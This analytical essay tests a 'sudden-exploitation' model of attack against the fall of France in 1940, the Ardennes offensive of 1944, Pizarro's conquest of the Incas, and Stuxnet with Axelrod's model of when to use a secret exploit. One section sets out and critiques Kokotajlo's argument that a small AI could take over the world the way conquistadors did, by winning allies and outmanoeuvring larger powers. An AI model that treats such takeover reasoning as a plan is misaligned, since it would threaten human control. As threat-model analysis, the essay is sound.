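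Other warnings came in the spring. Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament's army committee, toured the sector in March 1940 and reported on the 21st that its defences were "rudimentary, not to say embryonic". He thought the army relied too much on the woods and the river to protect Sedan. His report went to Gamelin and to Édouard Daladier, the war minister, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, an extract on a military history site. French intelligence had reported bridging equipment opposite Luxembourg on 13 March and a growing number of tanks two days later. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* attributes the failure to act on such reports to a common habit of sifting intelligence until it supports what commanders already believe.

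France knew about the weakness at Sedan but misjudged it, much as the US Navy misjudged the shallow water at Pearl Harbor. When Germany attacked, one reserve division, the 55th, held most of the sector. Many of its men were older reservists, and many of its bunkers were unfinished.

Three stronger French armies and most of the British Expeditionary Force had moved north into Belgium to meet the expected attack. One of the French armies, the Seventh, had been the best mobile reserve behind the front, but Gamelin's plan sent it to Breda in the Netherlands. HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign, calls this advance brilliant "for the wrong side". The German air force left the marching columns alone because each mile they covered took them further from Sedan.

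The U.S. War Department's *The German Armored Army* described the method during the war. The attacker first threatens a wide envelopment so that the defender commits its reserves, especially the most mobile ones, to the wings. The attacker then masses at a weak point in the center and accepts whatever losses the assault brings. The feint fits two of the model's claims because it keeps the defender's attention off the weakness and lengthens the defender's adaptation time.

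### From the river crossing to encirclement

Germany attacked in the west with 136 divisions. Seven armoured (panzer) divisions with about 1,500 tanks went through the Ardennes, and their columns stretched back a hundred miles from the frontier, according to Weapons and Warfare. The roads could barely carry them. Heavy Allied bombing of the traffic jams might have destroyed much of the German armour, but it never came. The claim that an attacker can concentrate at the weak point held here only because the Allies did not strike while the German columns were exposed.

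The crossing at Sedan on 13 May started badly for the Germans. French artillery pinned their infantry in hastily dug trenches, while their own artillery was stuck in traffic behind them. The boats had arrived without their crews. Christopher Miskimon describes how German aircraft took the place of the missing guns, bombing and strafing the French to keep them under cover. The infantry crossed that afternoon.

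The French corps at Sedan had a local reserve of two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks. The corps commander decided that evening to counterattack, but the attack began only the next morning, 14 May. By then German tanks were crossing a newly built bridge, and they defeated the counterattack. Stronger French armour arrived later that day, but its commander spread it along a defensive line instead of attacking.

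The German commanders disagreed about what to do with the bridgehead. Heinz Guderian, who led the corps at Sedan, wanted to drive west at once. His superior, Ewald von Kleist, tried to halt him so that the army could secure what it held. After a heated argument, Kleist allowed him another twenty-four hours, and Weapons and Warfare reports that Guderian advanced 80 km in that time. Further north, a second panzer corps was still stuck in traffic east of the river on 15 May. It broke through at Monthermé that morning, after the French Ninth Army had begun to withdraw.

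German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium from the rest of France. More than 300,000 troops escaped by sea from Dunkirk, but they left their heavy equipment behind, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Allies had needed to bring their best troops back from Belgium before the Germans reached the sea, but a week was not enough time. All four claims of the model held in the 1940 campaign.

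### How much of the victory was luck

German planners had not expected such a quick result. Guderian recalled in his memoirs that at a war game in February 1940 he proposed attacking across the Meuse on the fifth day. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, rejected the idea and wanted to wait for the infantry and attack on the ninth or tenth day. If Guderian remembered correctly, the French allowance of about nine days was close to Halder's estimate. The French erred by planning for the most likely German speed and keeping nothing in reserve in case the Germans moved faster.

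The historian Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that the German forces were measurably inferior to those of France and its allies, even in tanks, and that Germany's top commanders saw the attack as a gamble that was unlikely to succeed. He rejects moral decay and military ineffectiveness as explanations for the defeat. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Victory*, the French had expected a battle in central Belgium and were ready to fight it. According to the University of Sydney's summary, *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, May argues that the Allies' main error was misreading Germany's political and military intentions.

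Frieser reaches a similar conclusion from the German side in his book, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign. *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, an English edition published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 2013, presents his thesis that both armies were sound, both plans were reasonable, and neither German victory nor French defeat was inevitable.

In 1940 a weaker attacker beat a stronger defender by concentrating at a neglected point, which supports the sudden-exploitation model. But the attack succeeded because of several French mistakes in a row and one German general's refusal to stop, so it is poor evidence that such attacks usually work.

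In America's *Strange Victory*, a critic objects that May ends his book too soon. In June, French leaders fought over whether to continue the war, and the generals wanted to shift the blame for the disaster onto the politicians. The critic regards that struggle as part of the defeat. The encirclement destroyed much of the French army's best equipment and formations, but the armistice was also a political decision.

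Historians also dispute whether "blitzkrieg", or lightning war, was a German doctrine. According to the Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940*, Frieser defines it as the concentrated use of tanks and aircraft to confuse the enemy through surprise and speed, break through, and encircle enemy forces with wide thrusts. He argues that Germany had no worked-out doctrine of this kind in 1940. An article in the Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* supports this view and traces the belief in a deliberate design to unsupported assertions by Liddell Hart and to Guderian's memoirs, which it calls self-serving.

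Two US Army officers reached opposite conclusions in staff-college studies of German operational art, the skill of combining battles into a campaign. Richardson, in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, finds no major advance in it. Gukeisen, in *The Operational Art of Blitzkrieg*, describes a way of thinking about campaigns that had developed over twenty years. They may both be partly right, since an army can train its officers for years to act on their own initiative and still improvise a particular campaign. Kleist's attempts to halt Guderian are evidence against an agreed doctrine of deep pursuit. Whether the Germans followed a doctrine or improvised matters to the threat model because an adversary can reuse a doctrine, whereas an improvisation that depended on the enemy's mistakes may never work twice.

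### The same forest in December 1944

By the autumn of 1944 the Allies had driven the German army back to Germany's border. Hitler ordered a new offensive through the Ardennes, across the Meuse and on to the port of Antwerp. He hoped to cut Allied supply lines, encircle a third of the Allied ground forces and break up the coalition. The initial assault force had more than 200,000 men in thirteen infantry and seven panzer divisions, with nearly 1,000 tanks and almost 2,000 guns.

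Opposite them, the US First Army held 88 miles of front with only four divisions and a few smaller units. Two of the divisions were inexperienced and the other two were recovering from earlier battles. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American armies there, called the thin line "a calculated risk". He wanted his troops for attacks further north and south, where the terrain was better suited to an advance into Germany. According to *The Winter Counteroffensives*, another chapter of the US Army's official history, the supreme commander, General Dwight Eisenhower, had warned of a "nasty little Kasserine", a reference to an American defeat in Tunisia in 1943; he nevertheless left the troops where they were.

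Allied intelligence saw much of the German build-up but misread it. Officers noticed new German divisions opposite the Ardennes but concluded that the Germans were giving them experience in a quiet sector before sending them elsewhere. On 10 December the First Army's intelligence staff predicted an all-out German blow and reported that the Germans were recruiting soldiers who spoke "the American dialect". They placed the likely point of attack just north of the Ardennes and expected the Germans to strike the forces that most threatened the German heartland. On 15 December the corps in the path of two German armies stated that there was "nothing to report".

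Germany had attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, but in 1944 the Allies still thought another attack there unlikely because they believed Germany was too weak to make one. Hitler encouraged this mistake with a cover story that his reserves were for the defence of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial region, and even his own field commanders believed it until the last hours before the attack, according to the Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes*, a copy of an official American history.

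Allied commanders did not expect the German attack in December 1944, but they were largely right that Germany was weak. Field Marshals Gerd von Rundstedt and Walter Model, who had to carry out the plan, doubted that their forces could get more than halfway to Antwerp. They preferred a smaller encirclement around Aachen, but Hitler refused. The Germans had about enough fuel to get their tanks halfway to Antwerp, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The End of the Panzer Divisions I* (2019).

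### Why surprise was not enough

The offensive began before dawn on 16 December. German infantry outnumbered the Americans by about three to one overall and six to one where they concentrated, according to a history reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum. Even so, most of the American line held on the first day. In the north, the defenders of the Elsenborn ridge blocked three of the roads the German tanks needed.

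The Germans broke through at the Losheim Gap, a five-mile-wide corridor where a few platoons of American cavalry faced parts of two divisions. They surrounded two American regiments nearby and captured more than 7,000 men. Further south, one American regiment lost more than 80 per cent of its strength but delayed a panzer corps for forty-eight hours. Cirillo counts six American divisions against twenty German ones in these first days. By the fourth day, the number of American troops in the battle or on their way to it had doubled.

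Eisenhower ordered two armoured divisions towards the breach on the first day. On 17 December he committed the theatre reserve, including two airborne divisions, before his commanders had a clear picture of the attack. The reinforcements went to road junctions at St. Vith and Bastogne, because tanks and supply lorries could not easily leave the roads. On 19 December General George Patton promised to move his troops nearly a hundred miles and attack the German flank within seventy-two hours, and he did so on 22 December.

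The leading German armoured column, with over 100 tanks, was surrounded and almost out of fuel by 20 December. It had passed close to huge American fuel dumps without knowing they were there. On 23 December the weather cleared, and Allied aircraft flew an average of 3,000 sorties a day over the roads and railways that supplied the offensive. German spearheads came within about five miles of the Meuse. American tanks found one panzer division there without fuel and attacked it on Christmas Day.

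| | May 1940 | December 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's mobile reserve | In Belgium and the Netherlands | On its way within two days |
| Depth of the defence | Little behind the Meuse | Road junctions first, then the Meuse |
| Attacker's fuel | Enough to reach the Channel | Enough for about half the route |
| Air power | German aircraft supported the crossing | Allied aircraft cut supply once the sky cleared |
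| Attacker's progress | At the Meuse on day 3, at the Channel on day 11 | Within five miles of the Meuse after about nine days |

Surprise in 1944 won the Germans a few days and a bulge in the front, but no decisive gain. The Americans suffered about 81,000 casualties by the end of January while containing it. Estimates of German losses range from 67,200 to 103,000. Germany could not replace its losses, and Cirillo concludes that the failed offensives in the Ardennes and in Alsace brought the end of the war closer. An attacker who commits all available forces to one breach may have none left if the defender recovers.

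Several of the 1944 disadvantages would have been serious on their own. According to Indiana Military, Hasso von Manteuffel, who led one of the panzer armies, blamed the offensive's failure on too few troops, the unexpectedly quick Allied reaction, supply problems and poor use of reserves. The comparison with 1940 therefore cannot show that Eisenhower's reserves alone decided the battle.

The 1944 offensive exposes a tension between two of the model's claims. The Allies neglected the Ardennes that year because its few winding roads made it a poor route for an army, and those roads then slowed the German tanks and their fuel supplies. Cirillo writes that the forest terrain that guaranteed surprise would become a trap if the Americans fought long and well. A defender often overlooks a route because it is hard to use, and it may still be hard to use after an attacker has found it. In 1940 the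 roads were just as narrow, but the weather was dry, the opposition was light and nobody bombed the traffic jams.

### Biddle's account of when breakthroughs occur

The American defence scholar Stephen Biddle offers a general explanation in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that since about 1900 firepower has made it suicidal for large groups of troops to move in the open. Armies adapted with what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy down. Commanders hold a deep zone instead of a single line, keep reserves behind it, and concentrate forces at chosen points.

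Depth gives the defender time to bring reserves to the threatened place, because attackers who move from cover to cover advance slowly and have to fight through one position after another. If they hurry, they expose themselves and take heavy losses. Biddle therefore expects a breakthrough when the attacker has mastered the modern system and the defender has not, for example because most of the defending troops stand in a shallow forward line. When both sides use the system, a stronger attacker can gain ground but will seldom break through. On this account, a numerical advantage, such as the 3-to-1 ratio in the old rule, matters less than how each side uses its troops.

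One of Biddle's test cases is Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but a deep German defence stopped them.

The theory predicts the German breakthrough at Sedan. The French held a shallow position, their best reserve was far away, and the German assault troops were skilled at fighting in small groups.

Biddle's theory makes different predictions for December 1944 depending on which American forces the analyst counts. The front line was as thin as the French one in 1940, and the theory would predict a breakthrough if that line were the whole defence. But Eisenhower's reserves and the road junctions behind the line gave the defence depth, so with them included the theory predicts an attack that gains ground and then stops. The theory also predicts a weaker attack because much of the German infantry consisted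 of hastily trained conscripts who could not fight as the infantry of 1940 had. The battle fits Biddle's account, but it is not a clean test because fuel and weather also had large effects.

### The Maginot Line as an analogy

People who write about technology use the Maginot Line as shorthand for an expensive defence that the enemy goes around, and Westenberg's *The Maginot Illusion* uses it to explain why fortified systems fail. The French high command misjudged how quickly a modern army could cross the Ardennes, though Westenberg repeats the claim that it thought the region "impassable". Better information about the route would help a defender who makes either mistake, but one who expects a slow crossing can also protect itself by keeping a reserve within reach.

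In December 2025 the editorial board of the *New York Times* compared the American military to the France of 1940, in a series about the American military's alleged failure to adapt to modern technology. QOSHE's column *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France's Defeat Wrong* (2025) objects to this use of the history, and May's findings support the objection. If the Allies had more tanks than Germany, a shortage of modern weapons does not explain the defeat, and buying newer ones would not have corrected a plan that sent the reserve to Breda.

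Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Maginot Line more carefully, in an argument that extends to AI and the search for software flaws. They note that cost was a significant reason France did not extend the Line, and think it plausible that the defender would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. That depends on how France would have spent the extra money. French planners who already thought Sedan was safe could have put it into a stronger advance into Belgium, which would have left even more troops inside the encirclement.

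The comparison to a wall with a gap also leaves out what an attacker must do after getting through. Once the Germans had crossed the river at Sedan in 1940, they still had to reach the sea. Similarly, an intruder in a computer network often has further to go, because the first machine it enters is seldom the one it wants. The defender can still detect it and cut off the affected machines before it reaches its target. If getting through the gap were enough, the Germans would also have won in the Ardennes in 1944.

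## The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire

In November 1532, the Inca Empire, which ran along the Andes and the Pacific coast of South America, had tens of thousands of soldiers within a few miles of 168 Spanish invaders. The soldiers did not fight, largely because the Spaniards had captured their commander. Eisenhower, by contrast, could send his reserves to the Ardennes within two days of the German attack in 1944.

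### The ambush at Cajamarca

The empire had perhaps 10 million inhabitants (Lakeman, 2025, *Conquest of the Incas*). Around 1526 an epidemic, probably smallpox spreading overland from Spanish settlements, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of his other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, went to war over the succession. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar and took Cusco, the capital. Atahualpa was far to the north, with his army outside the town of Cajamarca, when Francisco Pizarro marched inland from the coast.

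Pizarro had 62 horsemen, 106 foot soldiers, four small cannon and about a dozen firearms. Estimates of Atahualpa's army at Cajamarca range from 30,000 to 80,000. Pizarro's brother Hernando admitted in his 1533 *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* that defenders in the mountain passes "could very easily have stopped us", since the horses could cross only by the roads. Atahualpa left the passes open and sent food. One of his captains had told him that the Spaniards were no warriors and that 200 men could beat them all.

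The Spaniards reached Cajamarca on 15 November and found the town almost empty. Pizarro could not defeat Atahualpa's army in the open, and a retreat would have risked pursuit through the passes. He decided to seize Atahualpa, who had agreed to visit him the next day.

On 16 November Pizarro hid his men in the halls around the town's walled square. Atahualpa set out at noon but stopped about half a mile away and sent word that he would spend the night there. Pizarro replied that he was waiting with supper. Atahualpa then continued into town, leaving his armed troops behind and bringing 5,000 or 6,000 attendants. Hernando Pizarro claims that the attendants had darts and slings under their shirts. Atahualpa's nephew Titu Cusi, who dictated an Inca account decades later, mentions only knives and lassos for hunting llamas.

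A friar came out to explain Christianity. Atahualpa threw the friar's book to the ground and demanded the return of everything the Spaniards had taken in his land. The Spaniards fired the cannon, charged on horseback, and killed the nobles who carried Atahualpa's litter until they could pull him out of it. Francisco Pizarro's only wound was a cut on the hand from one of his own men. The attack lasted about half an hour and killed around 2,000 people, with no Spanish deaths in most accounts.

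The troops outside the town offered no resistance, which Hernando Pizarro attributes to nightfall. When he rode to their camp the next morning, it was "as full of people as if none were wanting", and his brother Francisco told the troops to go home.

### What Atahualpa had overlooked

The empire's main weakness was political. Atahualpa had put his own governors in the principal towns, and relays of runners could carry his orders to Cusco in five days, so anyone who held him prisoner could use the same system through him. From captivity he ordered his subjects to fill a large room with gold as his ransom, and they began to send it. He also had Huáscar killed, in case Pizarro restored him to power, which removed the other man around whom the empire might have united. When Hernando Pizarro took a small party through the mountains to speed up the gold deliveries, townspeople received him with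 dancing. At Jauja one of Atahualpa's generals, who reportedly had 35,000 men, withdrew across a river instead of fighting him.

The Incas also had a technical weakness, as they lacked horses, steel and gunpowder, and their infantry had never faced cavalry. A messenger from the coast had already described the Spaniards' swords, guns and horses to Atahualpa's uncle, but the Incas who heard him answered that the Spaniards were few and had only two guns, and that the horses carried no weapons. That judgement may have been reasonable for a battle in the open, but it was disastrous when the Spaniards attacked a crowd without battle weapons in a walled square.

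Atahualpa also understood the value of a captured ruler, since he held one himself. He mistakenly thought that so small a force would not try to capture him. The case therefore resembles Pearl Harbor and Sedan, where the defenders knew of a route but misjudged whether the enemy could use it. Pizarro had a recent example to follow, because Hernán Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage in Mexico thirteen years earlier.

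### Forty years of fighting

Pizarro executed Atahualpa in July 1533 and marched on Cusco. By then he had 250 to 300 Spaniards and perhaps 40,000 indigenous allies, including Huanca, Cañari and Chachapoya fighters. They took the city in November. Pizarro ruled through Manco Inca, a half-brother of Atahualpa, but Manco escaped, raised an army and besieged Cusco for ten months in 1536 and 1537. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards then fought one another, and Pizarro's rivals assassinated him in 1541. The Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

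In *Inca Apocalypse*, a history of the conquest, Covey (2020) rejects the popular belief that the Inca world ended at Cajamarca. The publisher's description calls the conquest "an uncertain, disruptive process" rather than a decisive battlefield victory.

The ambush supports the first three claims of the sudden-exploitation model. A weakness existed, Pizarro saw how to use it before Atahualpa guarded against it, and he concentrated his whole force on one man in one square. Pizarro needed some luck for the second claim to hold, since Atahualpa could have defended a pass, kept his soldiers with him or stayed in his tent that night.

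The claim of decisive gain has less support. Capturing Atahualpa protected the Spaniards for eight months while they gathered reinforcements and allies, and the Incas never won back what they lost in that time. Yet more than three years after the ambush, the Inca ruler Manco could still raise an army and trap the Spaniards in Cusco, his capital. If he had retaken the city, historians might now describe the ambush at Cajamarca as a spectacular raid. The Spaniards took four decades to complete the conquest.

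The Spanish conquest also developed differently from the German offensive of 1944, which used up men and fuel that Germany could not replace. Pizarro's army grew after the first attack, and much of its new strength came from the empire's own subjects. An attacker who can recruit from the defender's population in this way does not need the first attack to win the whole war.

### Kokotajlo's argument from three conquests

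Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, applied this history to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo was writing for the research group AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought that an AI starting out in one laboratory could take over the world only if it became stronger than everyone else combined. He argued that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, and his four premises describe how weak it may be:

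1. It may start with "only a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power".
2. Its technology and its "diplomatic and strategic cunning" need only be somewhat better than its opponents'.
3. It may know very little about the place it is invading.
4. Its members may be fighting among themselves.

He concluded that a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think. He called the cases suggestive but said they prove nothing about AI, and he warned that he was not a historian.

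His other two cases come from the same period. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. The table is based on Kokotajlo's summaries, with Lakeman's figures for the Inca population and the later Spanish numbers.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, perhaps 10 million | Strategic ports |
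| European force | About 500, later 1,000 | 168, later over 1,000 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final assault | Some Inca generals and their forces | Crucial to his success |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before and during the invasion | None involved |
| Duration | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |

All three commanders also had enemies on their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, Pizarro's men fought a civil war, and Afonso took the port of Malacca against a rival's orders.

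Kokotajlo did not think technology alone could explain their victories. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have conquered Mexico. His "non-expert guess" was that the Europeans also had experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the people the Europeans attacked had never dealt with invaders of this kind.

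In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given that June, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. This describes Peru after 1532 well, but it differs from the sudden-exploitation model. A force that grows with each victory can win without a decisive first blow, and its opponents have more than one chance to stop it.

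### Disease and technology

Readers of the post most often objected that the conquests were mainly due to disease. Several cited the popular histories of Jared Diamond and Charles Mann. One added that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century because Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed Native Americans. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had seized the emperor and been driven out of the city.

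Kokotajlo also argued that if a force can defeat an empire 10,000 times its size, and disease explains nine-tenths of that difference, the force can still defeat one 1,000 times its size. His critic answered that a state that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo thought the loss at the time was nearer half. He added a caveat to his post, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", and later withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

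Atahualpa had plenty of soldiers at Cajamarca, so who the epidemic killed seems to have mattered more than how many. It killed an emperor and his heir, and the war that followed divided the Inca nobility. Manco, whom Pizarro made his puppet ruler, had escaped the killings that one of Atahualpa's generals carried out in Cusco. Kokotajlo accepts that disease helped the Spanish by causing chaos, but thinks civil wars are common enough for an attacker to find one without an epidemic.

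Another reader disputed the second premise by quoting a military historian who said Native American armies were thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in weaponry. The historian argued that horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations mattered more than guns, and that a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but thought people exaggerated the gap. Many Spaniards in Mexico gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and plenty of them died in battle.

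The important technology for Afonso was probably the ship. Portuguese vessels could sail against the monsoon winds, which local fleets mostly could not do. When a reader pointed this out, Kokotajlo became more confident that technology had been necessary. These cases give only weak support to the premise that a modest lead is enough, because an advantage that looks modest overall can still be overwhelming in the one kind of fighting that decides a campaign.

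### Who did the conquering

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), disputes the story that a handful of Spaniards brought down great empires. According to a summary of the book, Cortés had 6,000 native allies when he first reached the Aztec capital and 200,000 at the final assault. Publishers Weekly's review describes the conquest, in Restall's account, as "in many respects a civil war between natives". ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that he attributed the Aztec defeat to a combination of disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

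If Restall is right, comparing 500 Spaniards with an empire of millions is misleading, because the armies at the end were of similar size. Kokotajlo accepts the numbers and has said that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. He treats this as part of his argument, since a small group gains power by winning allies. He was puzzled that the Spaniards ended up in charge, when a local ruler might have used them against his rivals and then discarded them. He attributed this partly to cunning but "mostly other things", which he did not specify.

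Restall's correction applies less to the ambush. A few Cañari chiefs had come to Cajamarca with Pizarro, but they stood aside and watched. The Spaniards captured Atahualpa on their own but needed their allies to conquer his empire.

### Chosen cases and failed expeditions

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient examples. He argued that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Cortés and Pizarro had also led him to predict a third case before he looked for one and found Afonso. But he was looking for another success, and finding one does not show how many similar attempts failed.

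At the talk, a listener asked about conquistadors who had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He argued that these parties had found no other great empire to attack, so their deaths do not count as defeats by an empire. Their deaths still suggest lower odds of success for an expedition setting out, since it has to survive long enough to find a weakness. Kokotajlo also thought it likely that some attempts to conquer India had failed.

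A reader of Kokotajlo's post offered more direct counterexamples from Africa and Brazil. Peoples there sometimes played the Europeans against one another, and difficult terrain and the lack of a central government made a quick takeover impossible. An invader who captured one chief would still have had to deal with all the others.

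## Stuxnet and the choice of when to use a secret weakness

Pizarro had to act within a day of reaching Cajamarca, but a spy agency that knows of a secret flaw in an enemy's computers can usually wait for months or years. Waiting is risky because the software's maker may fix the flaw or a rival may find it. But using the flaw may reveal it to the victim, who can then close it.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed this dilemma in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). He grouped double agents, broken codes and new weapons as resources for surprise, which their owner can seldom use without risking exposure. The historian Anthony Cave Brown claims that British leaders left Coventry to German bombers in 1940 to protect Ultra, their intelligence from decoded German messages. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute the story.

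Axelrod's central result is that the owner should use the resource whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and save it otherwise. He illustrates this with a dice game in which the roll sets the stakes and the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good one. A player who acts on every roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, the best possible result, while waiting for a six loses $3. A threshold is the best rule for this type of game, but not for every game in which the present situation influences the next.

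The stakes depend on how important the event is and how relevant the resource is to it. A secret about the enemy's tanks is of little use in an air battle. In peacetime, if important events are rare and the resource loses value every year, its owner has a reason to use it for a lesser aim, such as misleading the other side about which weapons to buy.

### The value of a resource that may not last

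Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. Their "resource" is the whole means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target, which may combine several zero-days with help from an insider. Its value depends on four things:

- The stakes, s, are what the attacker can gain from using the resource now. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the odds of various stakes in future years.
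- Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it now.
- The discount rate, w, is the present worth of a gain that comes a year later. Axelrod and Iliev use 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Stealth in this sense includes cases where the victim notices an attack but does not fix the flaw, so the attacker can use the resource again.

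The attacker chooses a threshold, T, and attacks in any year when the stakes are at least that high. Let p be the chance of such stakes in a given year, and G the average gain when they occur. In a year when the attacker uses the resource, it collects G and keeps a chance of using it again, worth wSV. In any other year it collects nothing and keeps wPV. The value of the resource, V, is therefore:

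V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

Solving for V gives:

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Raising the threshold makes attacks rarer but increases their average gain. The best threshold maximizes V.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose that each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and that using the resource halves its chance of surviving the year, so S is half of P. With high persistence, P = 0.9 and S = 0.45. An attacker with a threshold of 3 attacks in four years out of six, for an average gain of 4.5, so pG is 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.81) + (2/3 × 0.405), or 0.46, and V is 3/0.46 = 6.52. The table gives V for every threshold, both at this persistence and at a low persistence of 0.1.

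| Threshold | Chance of attack each year | Average gain | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.88 | **3.66** |
| 2 | 83% | 4 | 6.32 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | **6.52** | 3.19 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 6.37 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 5.64 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 17% | 6 | 3.88 | 1.09 |

If the resource has high persistence, the attacker should wait when the stakes are 1 or 2 and attack when they are 3 or more. If it has low persistence, the attacker should attack at once, whatever the stakes, because the resource will probably be useless next year.

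Attacking now yields s plus a future worth wSV, while waiting yields a future worth wPV. The attacker should therefore attack when s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value that an attack puts at risk. In the example, this threshold is 2.64 with high persistence and 0.16 with low persistence.

High stealth also lowers the threshold, because an attacker who can reuse the resource risks little by using it. When Axelrod and Iliev hold persistence at 0.8 and raise stealth from 0.1 to 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 and the value of the resource rises from 4.29 to 12.50.

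An attacker also has more reason to wait when the stakes vary more. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns about the same every year, so he has no reason to wait. States sometimes face events far more important than usual, which Axelrod and Iliev represent by changing the six possible stakes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In the high-persistence example, the attacker should now wait for 16 or 32, so it attacks in only a third of years, compared with two-thirds when the stakes ran from 1 to 6.

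They offer a few benchmarks for real values of S and P. The average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, which implies a stealth (S) of about 0.31 if discovery is equally likely on any day. Other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which puts persistence (P) at about 0.98. The 6.9-year life expectancy in RAND's collection of exploits suggests a lower persistence, about 0.87.

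### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It attacked the control system of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to concentrate the part usable in reactors or bombs. Axelrod and Iliev treat the United States and Israel as the attackers.

The Stuxnet worm used four zero-days to load itself from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and gain full control of a machine. It then made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them. It also stopped the control panel from showing the change in speed, erased itself when it had finished, and escaped detection for 17 months.

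Axelrod and Iliev report that Stuxnet temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant. They estimate that the attack delayed the enrichment programme by about six months, although Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months.

They conclude that the attackers' timing fits the model. Stuxnet probably had low persistence, since it relied on four separate flaws, and its stealth was comparatively good. The stakes were high because delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb. All three factors favour early use, and the attackers apparently used the worm as soon as they could.

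The claim about persistence is the weakest part of this explanation. Even if losing any one flaw would have disabled the worm, four flaws as persistent as the browser flaws would have a combined persistence of at least 0.93, or about 0.56 using RAND's life expectancy. Neither is low enough that an attacker would have to hurry, so the high stakes and good stealth explain the timing better.

Stuxnet's code accidentally spread beyond Natanz, which exposed the attackers' methods. Axelrod and Iliev identify two further consequences that the planners may not have weighed properly. The attack broke a precedent against using computers for industrial sabotage, which they count as a loss. Operators of power stations and other infrastructure, in America and elsewhere, also learned from it that attacks on industrial control systems were a real danger. They count this as a benefit, although it presumably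 made later attacks of the same kind harder.

Stuxnet supports the first three claims of the sudden-exploitation model, because the attackers found weaknesses that the defender had missed and concentrated four of them on one plant, but the gain was not decisive. Stuxnet's designers made Iran take longer to adapt by keeping the damage small enough to look like ordinary breakdowns, which also made it easier to repair. A worm that wrecked every centrifuge at once would have done more harm but revealed the attack immediately.

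### Three other cases

Shortly after the exposure of Stuxnet, Iran attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations but did not reach the company's critical systems, which were on isolated networks. Aramco noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Errors in the program suggest the attackers rushed it. Axelrod and Iliev think that Iran's leaders felt they had to show audiences at home and abroad that they were not passive, and that these high stakes explain why Iran immediately used a resource with little stealth.

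In its long-running espionage against American companies, the Chinese army used its resources when the stakes were only moderate. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected the resources to expire soon, or expected high stealth against at least some of its targets. Some victims took years to notice the espionage, and many had not installed fixes for known flaws. China denies responsibility.

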